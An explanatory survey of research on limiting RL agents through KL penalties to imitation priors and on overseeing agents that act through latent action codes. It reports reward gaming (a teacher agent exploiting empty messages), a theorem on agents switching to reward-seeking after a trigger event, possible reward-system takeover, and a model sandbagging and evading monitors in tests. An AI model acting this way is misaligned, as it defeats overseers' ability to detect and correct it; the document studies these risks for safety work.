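*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen and colleagues, argues that better imitation won't fully solve the problem. When the agent meets a situation its demonstrators never faced, the recordings don't determine what they would have done, so a careful imitator has to spread its probability over many possibilities, including some the demonstrators would have refused. It should be especially slow to dismiss simple possibilities, since simple explanations are often right.

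The paper makes this precise with an ideal learner called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could predict the demonstrators a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Adding a few instructions to any program that predicts the demonstrators well can turn it into one that makes the same predictions until a certain event first occurs and predicts reward-seeking behavior from then on. The two programs are equally accurate before the event, so no amount of data from before it can distinguish them. If the added instructions took 14 bits, the altered program would have 2^−14, or about 1/16,000, of the original's weight. Real instructions would probably be longer, which would make the weight smaller but never zero.

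An RL agent can exploit this remaining weight. It imitates people until the event, which adds no KL divergence, then switches to seeking reward. In the 14-bit example, the switch adds at most 14 × log 2, or about 9.7 nats. Each reward-seeking action makes the altered programs look more accurate, so Bayes' rule shifts weight to them and further actions of the same kind add little divergence. Most of the divergence therefore comes from the switch, however long the agent seeks reward afterwards.

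Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 states the general result. Suppose an event happens for the first time. For any reward target below the highest achievable, some policy beats the target while its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is no more than a constant plus the lengths of the shortest programs that

- compute the reward,
- recognize the event, and
- compute a number that depends on the target and on how probable the learner found the history so far.

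The last of these is hard to interpret, but accepting a slightly lower target can make it short.

The limit doesn't depend on how well the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent runs. More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. The improvement is extremely slow because new simple events, such as a computer's clock reaching a particular date, keep occurring.

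The theorem assumes that the imitator and the agent's model of the world are both this ideal learner, which no real computer can run. It also requires a reward that a program can calculate. It proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that RL will find it. A policy with nearly the highest possible reward isn't necessarily harmful, but Cohen and colleagues argue separately that it often would be, for example if a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the system that calculates it.

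Less extreme versions of that problem are common and are called reward over-optimization. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained language models on a simplified reward and tracked a more accurate one that the models never received. As the models moved away from their starting policy, the accurate reward first rose and then fell. A KL penalty can stop training near the peak, but only if developers choose its strength well, and they usually don't have the accurate reward to guide them.

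### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's prior. After each reply, another model rated how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. The teacher's total KL budget was either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

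With 20 nats of KL divergence allowed, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and were worth half a point each. Empty messages took up so little space that the two could exchange many more turns and collect half a point for each. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added very little KL divergence. The teacher also learned to leave out blank lines to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same strategy with moderate success.

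With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the prior does in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior is further from human behavior than its KL divergence from Mixtral suggests.

Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same halved the average divergence per token. The teacher with a 10-nat budget sent empty messages about as often as before, and the one with a 20-nat budget sent them more often. A developer who watched only the average would have thought the longer conversations were closer to normal. In comparisons of transcripts, another language model rated Mixtral's untrained teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and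 above the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that RL can push an imitator into a simple behavior that can then continue with little added KL penalty. It doesn't show that the most rewarding strategies are generally simple, and the behavior in this case, silence, harmed nobody. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian learner, the results come from six successful training runs, and nobody has repeated the test in this form on a policy cloned from video.

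A policy that presses keys has simple behaviors of its own, such as standing still, holding down one key or clicking the same button repeatedly. People sometimes do each of these, so a cloned policy will assign high probability to continuing them once they have begun. If a reward happened to favor one of them, an agent might incur a KL penalty for starting it and then continue with almost no further penalty, as the teacher did.

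The driving and Diplomacy results are compatible with this. Those studies measured how closely agents resembled people on average, in situations much like those in the human data, and with rewards that favored fitting in. The teacher, by contrast, was rewarded for odd behavior and had enough budget to pursue it. An agent could score well on realism in thousands of ordinary scenes and still do something no driver would do in an unfamiliar one.

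### Stricter limits

Some other distance measures would be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the total probability the agent has moved from some actions to others. If the agent moved 1 percent of the probability to an action that people never take, the distance would be only 0.01, even if the prior were a perfect model of people. KL(new policy ‖ prior) would be infinite in that case.

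Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the agent differently. A quantilizer ranks all the courses of action that the prior might produce by expected reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their probabilities under the prior. No course of action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the prior, so expected harm of any kind can rise by at most the same factor, even if developers didn't anticipate that harm.

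A quantilizer diverges from the prior by log(1/f), which is 10 nats when f = 1/22,026. A KL budget of that size allowed a one-in-a-billion event to rise to 52 percent, but the quantilizer can raise it only to about one in 45,000 because it limits the increase for every outcome. KL divergence is an average, so it permits an enormous increase in one very unlikely outcome.

The guarantee applies to whole courses of action. If an agent instead picked from the better half of its options at each step, the factor of two would compound over the 12,000 steps of a ten-minute game. Quantilizers also give up a lot of skill. With this value of f, the agent would do about as well as the best of 22,000 games by the cloned policy. VPT's general policy never got past crafting tables in 2,500 games, so even its best game in 22,000 would probably not include a diamond pickaxe.

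A quantilizer also relies on its prior. If an imitator gives a simple reward-seeking strategy a probability of one in 16,000, a quantilizer that can multiply probabilities by up to 22,026 could choose that strategy with certainty.

Cohen and colleagues propose basing the penalty on a different prior, the cautious imitator that asks for help, though nobody yet knows how to build it in practice. If its assumptions hold, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

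The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask, since in an unfamiliar situation there may be no action that fits its KL budget. The researchers expect the restriction to hold back very capable agents. It also wouldn't prevent harmful actions that people take, even if they take them very rarely. If the demonstrators would delete the only copy of a folder once in a billion tasks, an agent with a budget of 10 nats could still delete it about half the time.

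## Can people oversee an agent that acts through latent action codes?

An agent can stay close to human behavior on average and still take one harmful action, so developers may also want a supervisor, a person or a program, to stop dangerous actions before they happen. The supervisor has to know what the agent is about to do, which is harder when the policy chooses latent actions because the codes have no preset meaning.

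### From camera to command

Suppose a robot has to push a cup toward the back of a kitchen counter. The policy receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs code 17. An action decoder turns the code into motor commands that move the robot's hand five centimeters forward. The next image shows whether the cup has moved.

The supervisor can understand the first image and the instruction, but can't tell from them what the policy will choose. The policy chooses code 17, which is only a number until someone has worked out what it does. The motor commands give a direction, a distance and a speed, but the supervisor has only a moment to check them and can't tell from them whether the robot is trying to move the cup or has failed to detect it.

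FDM-1, the computer-use model, needs no action decoder because it outputs key presses and mouse movements. Standard Intelligence also trained it to predict where it will click next with each mouse movement, which makes the movements more accurate. In principle, a monitor could use this prediction to look up the button at that position before the cursor arrives. But whether a readable command is harmful depends on the context. Cmd+V, for example, may paste a shopping list or a password. At 30 frames a second, the agent also makes 108,000 choices an hour, too many for a person to check.

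| | Key presses | Discrete codes | Continuous codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FDM-1 | UniVLA | WALA |
| Output of the policy | Key presses and mouse movements | Codes from a fixed codebook | A list of numbers for each step of a movement |
| What a supervisor can read in it | The command, but not its purpose | Nothing until someone labels the codes | Nothing without a model that interprets the numbers |
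| What turns it into a command | Nothing further needed | Action decoder | Action decoder |

Some robots that learned from latent actions, such as LAPA's, have no codes for a supervisor to read when they act. Zheng and colleagues describe another design, ALAM, whose policy generates latent action codes and robot commands together, but the robot carries out only the commands. The codes a supervisor reads in ALAM may therefore not match the robot's movement. In WALA, the action decoder receives only the policy's codes, so everything that determines the movement has to pass through them.

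### Working out what a code does

Before the robot moves, developers can check a code by giving it to the latent-action model's predictor with the current image and looking at the frame it predicts. Xiang and colleagues rendered codes from human videos in other scenes, and the motion changed as expected, but they show only three examples. Lee and colleagues found that LAPA's codes also encode what the later frame looks like, so a convincing image doesn't prove that the code describes the movement.

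The picture and the motor commands also come from different networks, so the predictor might show the hand stopping short of a glass while the action decoder moves it two centimeters farther. Zheng and colleagues point out that a latent action may describe a rough visual change but leave out timing, force or the state of the gripper. For example, a picture of a hand around an egg could look the same whether the robot was about to hold the egg or crush it.

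WALA would need extra work before anyone could use this check. Liu and colleagues don't run its predictor while the robot is acting, and the predictor forecasts image features and distances from the camera instead of ordinary pictures. A person could look at a map of the distances, but would need another model to interpret the features. Robots that use explicit visual plans are easier to check because a person can inspect the predicted goal image or path that a separate controller tries to follow.

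Another check is to label codes by their effects, as Genie's players did informally with its eight codes. This takes more work with a larger codebook, such as the 256 codes in *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), which were learned from recorded robot actions instead of video. In one of the paper's simulated tests, each movement lasts eight steps and has one code per step. The decoder reconstructs the movement from the sequence, so a code's effect may depend on the codes around it. Someone could label all 256 codes, but not all 256⁸ (about 18 billion billion) possible sequences of eight.

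Continuous codes can't be listed, but a classifier can learn to label them. In *CARE* (2026), a classifier had to identify a simulated robot's task from the first image and nine codes. It was right 84.2 percent of the time with CARE's codes and 64.1 percent with LAPA's, compared with 31.0 percent from the image alone. Codes can therefore reveal a good deal about a familiar task. But such a classifier can only choose from the labels it has learned, so it would give a familiar label to a harmful act that wasn't among them.

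How much a code reveals about the task also depends on how it was learned. *PAIR* (2026) compared its robot policy's internal codes with codes learned from actions alone. Simple classifiers identified the type of movement more than 90 percent of the time from either kind, but they identified the task 87.8 percent of the time from PAIR's codes and only 35.2 percent from the action-only codes. A code can therefore reveal how the robot will move without revealing the task.

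### Recovering the real action from a code

Developers who have robot recordings can test codes more directly by training a simple model, called a probe, to recover the recorded action from each code. *TERRA* (Ding, Shah and Tian, 2026) did this on 29 collections of robot recordings. With TERRA's codes, the probe's error was 72 percent of the error from always guessing the same action, compared with 79 percent for UniVLA's codes and 82 percent for LAPA-style codes. When a distracting object moved across the picture, these figures rose to 76, 86 and 93 percent, although the robot's actions were the same.

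A more complex probe might recover more, and an action decoder that also receives the current image has more information available. Still, a supervisor who relied on a probe like this would know only roughly how the robot was about to move. The test also used codes inferred from recorded clips, where the encoder had access to later frames, rather than codes that a policy chose while controlling a robot.

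Speed is especially hard to recover from latent action codes. Suppose one robot lowers a glass quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly and slams it onto the counter. If the encoder compares only the first and last images, both movements get the same code. When Ding and colleagues used a probe to recover how the action changed over time from codes of this kind, its error was 98 percent of a constant guess's error. Information about the images in between reduced this to 91 percent. A supervisor would therefore learn much more about the speed from the motor commands.

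### When the scene changes the meaning

A label for a latent action code is useful only if the code means the same thing in other scenes, and ordinary training doesn't require that. *Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training that never compares codes from different clips.

Researchers trained a probe to recognize eight actions, including walking forward and looking up, from latent action codes for computer-generated scenes. The codes came from their method, which links each code to the direction in which a pretrained network's image features change. In first-person scenes like those the probe had trained on, it scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed actions and false alarms. In third-person scenes, it scored 0.63. With codes from AdaWorld, an earlier method, the probe scored 0.60 in first-person scenes and 0.48 in third-person scenes.

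Probes transfer even less well between people and robots. *WLA³* (2026) tested probes trained on videos of people on videos of robots, and vice versa. On twelve types of action that both performed, the probes were right 21 percent of the time on average, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing. A supervisor therefore couldn't safely label codes by watching people and then use the same labels for a robot.

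Ding and colleagues measured the change in the predicted effect itself. They took a code from one robot clip, applied it in another scene from the same collection, and used a probe to infer which action would have produced the predicted change. After ordinary training, the probe's error was 27 percentage points higher in the least similar quarter of scenes than in the most similar quarter. TERRA reduces this by adding a loss of

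1 − cos(e, e′),

where e is the observed effect in the original scene and e′ the predicted effect in the new one. The loss is zero if the two effects point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. Together with some other additions, it cut the increase in error to 9 points. It didn't help everywhere, though. In seven of the 29 collections, the error in less similar scenes was higher than after ordinary training, and in one it ended up worse than that of a constant guess.

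Consistency tests can also give false reassurance, because a code that barely affects the prediction will seem to have the same effect everywhere. *CLAW* (2026) found that its own codes and AdaWorld's depended about equally little on the scene they came from, but CLAW scored 9 and AdaWorld 2.6 on a measure of how strongly the codes influenced the prediction.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses a different test. It infers a code from one video, applies it to a second, infers the code again from the predicted result, and applies that code to the first video. The code passes if the original movement comes back, but it can pass this test without meaning the same thing in both videos. If code 17 meant "forward" in the first and "left" in the second, and the encoder had learned both meanings, the original movement would still come back.

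These results are averages. A supervisor also needs to know how often an allowed action becomes dangerous when the scene changes, which none of these tests measures.

### Why banning a code doesn't work

Suppose code 17 always moves the robot's hand five centimeters forward. This movement is useful when the cup is in front of the hand, but it injures a person whose fingers are there. If the robot uses the code 1,000 times and fingers are in the way 10 times, banning the code would prevent 10 injuries but also block 990 harmless movements. The ban wouldn't protect someone standing to the left of the hand, who could be injured by the code that moves it left. Banning every code that could hurt someone would mean banning nearly every movement.

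A better rule would block code 17 only when there are fingers in front of the hand. As long as the camera detects them, this stops the 10 dangerous movements and allows the other 990. But suppose the code moves the hand forward in 95 percent of scenes and to the left in the rest. The rule then checks the wrong side on 50 of the 1,000 occasions. It might allow the hand to hit someone on the left, or stop the hand because of fingers it wouldn't have touched.

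If the codes are continuous, developers would have to ban a range of them rather than a single code, and they would need evidence that every code in that range had a similar effect in the scenes where the robot works.

### Where to put a constraint

A constraint on the codes can take effect before the robot has a command to carry out. For example, a program could reject a code if the frame rendered by the predictor showed the hand touching a person. But this depends on both the code and the predictor being reliable, and the evidence for that is weak.

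Developers can also build limits into the action decoder. Zheng and colleagues note that a decoder may need to account for joint limits, collisions and the state of the gripper. The decoder's output, unlike the codes, is in physical units, so developers can set a maximum speed directly. A fixed cap on the output is safer than a limit the decoder has only learned from examples, which may fail in an unfamiliar situation.

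The third option is to check the final command. Zheng and colleagues list several established safeguards that developers can add around a learned policy, including limits on where the robot may move and checks for collisions. Another is constraint projection, which replaces a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one. If a is the policy's command and S is the set of commands allowed in the current situation, the robot carries out the command a′ in S that minimizes

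‖a′ − a‖².

Suppose the policy's command would move the robot's hand five centimeters forward, a person's fingers are three centimeters away, and the hand must stay at least one centimeter from them. The nearest allowed command moves the hand two centimeters. The check works the same way whatever code the policy produced, so nobody has to interpret the code.

This makes the final command the best place to prevent collisions, but not to prevent every kind of harm. A robot that pours bleach into a pan of soup may stay within every limit on speed, force and position. To stop it, a monitor would have to recognize that the bottle contains bleach and that the pan is being used to cook food.

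On a computer, developers can often enforce a constraint at the point where the system carries out a command. If the agent's account has no permission to delete a folder, the deletion fails whether the agent clicks a button or presses a key. A check on the click alone would have to work out what the button does.

Ding et al. and Liu et al. evaluate their codes by task success and by how well they represent movement. Neither group reports whether a constraint at any of these three points prevents harm.

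### Monitoring without reading the codes

Some monitors use the policy's internal activity or the camera images, so they may not need readable codes. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains simple probes on successful demonstrations to estimate how far a robot has progressed through its task. If the estimate departs from the expected progress, the monitor raises an alarm. Developers don't need examples of failure to train the monitor.

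*RoboMonitor* (2026) uses a monitor separate from the policy to estimate from camera images which phase the task has reached and whether the robot has failed or finished. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a general vision-language model to judge from the video so far whether the robot is failing. Either approach could work with a policy that uses latent action codes, because the camera shows the robot's movements regardless of how the policy produced them.

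The kitchen robot needs a monitor that can give a warning before the hand moves. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. Its monitor learns from successful and failed attempts, predicts the situation after a proposed action, and estimates the risk of failure. Because the estimate depends on both the action and the scene, the monitor could in principle allow a forward movement toward a cup and reject the same movement toward someone's fingers.

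However, all four monitors check for task failure, and a robot can complete its task while doing harm. If it puts the cup in the right place but breaks a glass on the way, its progress may look normal. False alarms are another problem, because a monitor that wrongly flags one action in a thousand would cause 108 interruptions an hour for an agent like FDM-1.

Researchers can also look for concepts inside the policy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) grouped parts of a policy's network by the words they were associated with. Activating these groups changed the robot's behavior in simulation and on a real arm. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, since a probe can find information that the policy never uses.

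Such work is recent. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls the field "significantly underexplored", and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that several well-known robot policies appeared without any analysis of their internal representations. In October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reported finding no earlier systematic study of how such policies internally process changes in their instructions. Much of this research concerns policies that output robot actions, such as OpenVLA and π0.5, so its findings may not apply to policies that output latent codes.

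### Acting without written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. An agent about to delete a folder might write that the folder is a duplicate, and a monitor could check whether that is true. FDM-1 and policies that output only codes don't write out their reasoning, so a supervisor can see an action but not the mistaken assumption behind it. In the kitchen, the same forward movement might clear space on the counter or start to push the cup off the far side, and it could take several more movements to find out which.

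Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why an agent acts. An agent that has learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, as Lu and colleagues' agent did, may give plausible explanations that aren't the real reasons for its actions.

Even reasoning that a model develops for itself can become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a language model released in September, reports that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI coauthors had already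 described monitoring a model's reasoning as valuable but "fragile".

Less readable reasoning doesn't necessarily mean worse behavior. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as its predecessor. But if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, they could have missed some misconduct, which would explain part of the decline.

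OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Probes and checks on actions are therefore useful for language models too, but that doesn't make latent codes easier to oversee. Astra's monitors can still read its reasoning alongside its actions, and OpenAI has at least measured how often those monitors fail.

None of these projects reports a comparable test for latent codes. Such a test would put a simulated robot in situations where researchers knew which choices were harmful. Supervisors would first see only the images and final commands, then also the labeled codes or rendered frames. The researchers could count how many additional harmful actions the supervisors stopped in time when they had the codes or frames, and how many harmless actions they stopped by mistake.
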